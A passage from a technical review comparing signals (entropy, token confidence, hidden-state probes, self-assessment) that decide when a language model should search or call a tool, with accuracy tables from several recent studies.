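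The test also has to be large enough. If exactly one of two triggers leads to a right answer on 10% of questions, the test needs about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two percentage points in accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the answer tests above used about 500 per dataset.

### How close recent studies come

Qian and colleagues matched the search rate exactly, used 2,000 questions per dataset, and kept the model and documents the same. They retrieved from a small set of candidate paragraphs for each question. With searches on exactly half of the HotpotQA questions, a small Qwen model had these accuracies:

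| How the system chose the questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 27.9% |
| Mean entropy | 32.5% |
| Lowest token confidence | 32.7% |
| Trained combination of confidence, search scores and length | 32.7% |
| Perfect choice | 45.9% |

Token probabilities achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice, and training a classifier on extra features didn't increase it. A good probe would have plenty of room to improve on this, but the study didn't include one. In a smaller test, the best trigger changed when the researchers searched a larger pool of paragraphs, which is another reason to test triggers with the search engine they will be used with.

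Other recent papers each leave out part of the comparison. *CalVerT* (2026) tests both an entropy trigger and SeaKR, but it sets the entropy threshold so that the model searches 40% of the time and uses a fixed threshold for SeaKR. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* keeps the settings of the FLARE and DRAGIN papers but compares only methods that need no training.

The closest test is from Sun and colleagues, who changed only the signal that decides whether Qwen3-4B should use a tool. The rest of the system stayed the same, including the sentence that starts the model's reply. One alternative to the probe asks the model whether it can manage without a tool and uses the probability it gives to "No". Another uses the probability that the reply begins with a tool call. The table shows accuracy on 2,250 tasks, with average tool calls per task in brackets:

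| Signal | More calls | Fewer calls | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 90.4% (0.76) | 88.5% (0.58) | 84.8% (0.46) |
| Asking the model | 87.1% (0.76) | 85.5% (0.62) | 81.4% (0.50) |
| Probability of a tool call | 85.6% (0.76) | 82.9% (0.60) | 78.4% (0.45) |

The probe was 3 to 6 points more accurate with a similar number of calls. This is good evidence that hidden states can improve a decision, all else being equal. But the probe had trained on 900 similar tasks, while the other signals had no training. The probability of starting a tool call also differs from uncertainty about a fact, which FLARE and DRAGIN are meant to measure. The system decides only once, before writing, so the test doesn't show whether a probe would find a wrong year in a biography.

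The probe's advantage may also come partly from recognising hard tasks. A second probe, trained only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, reached 82.2% with 0.47 calls per task, which put it between the main probe and the other signals.

Predicting the need for a search was harder than predicting the need for a tool. On six question-answering datasets, the AUC of probes trained on each dataset was 0.64–0.84, compared with 0.95 for the same model on the tool tasks. On 250 HotpotQA questions, the probe cut searches from 802 to 404 while accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.8%, a difference of seven questions. Telling the model that it had to use the search tool cut searches to 367 and left accuracy at 26.0%. These search tests didn't include a token-probability trigger.
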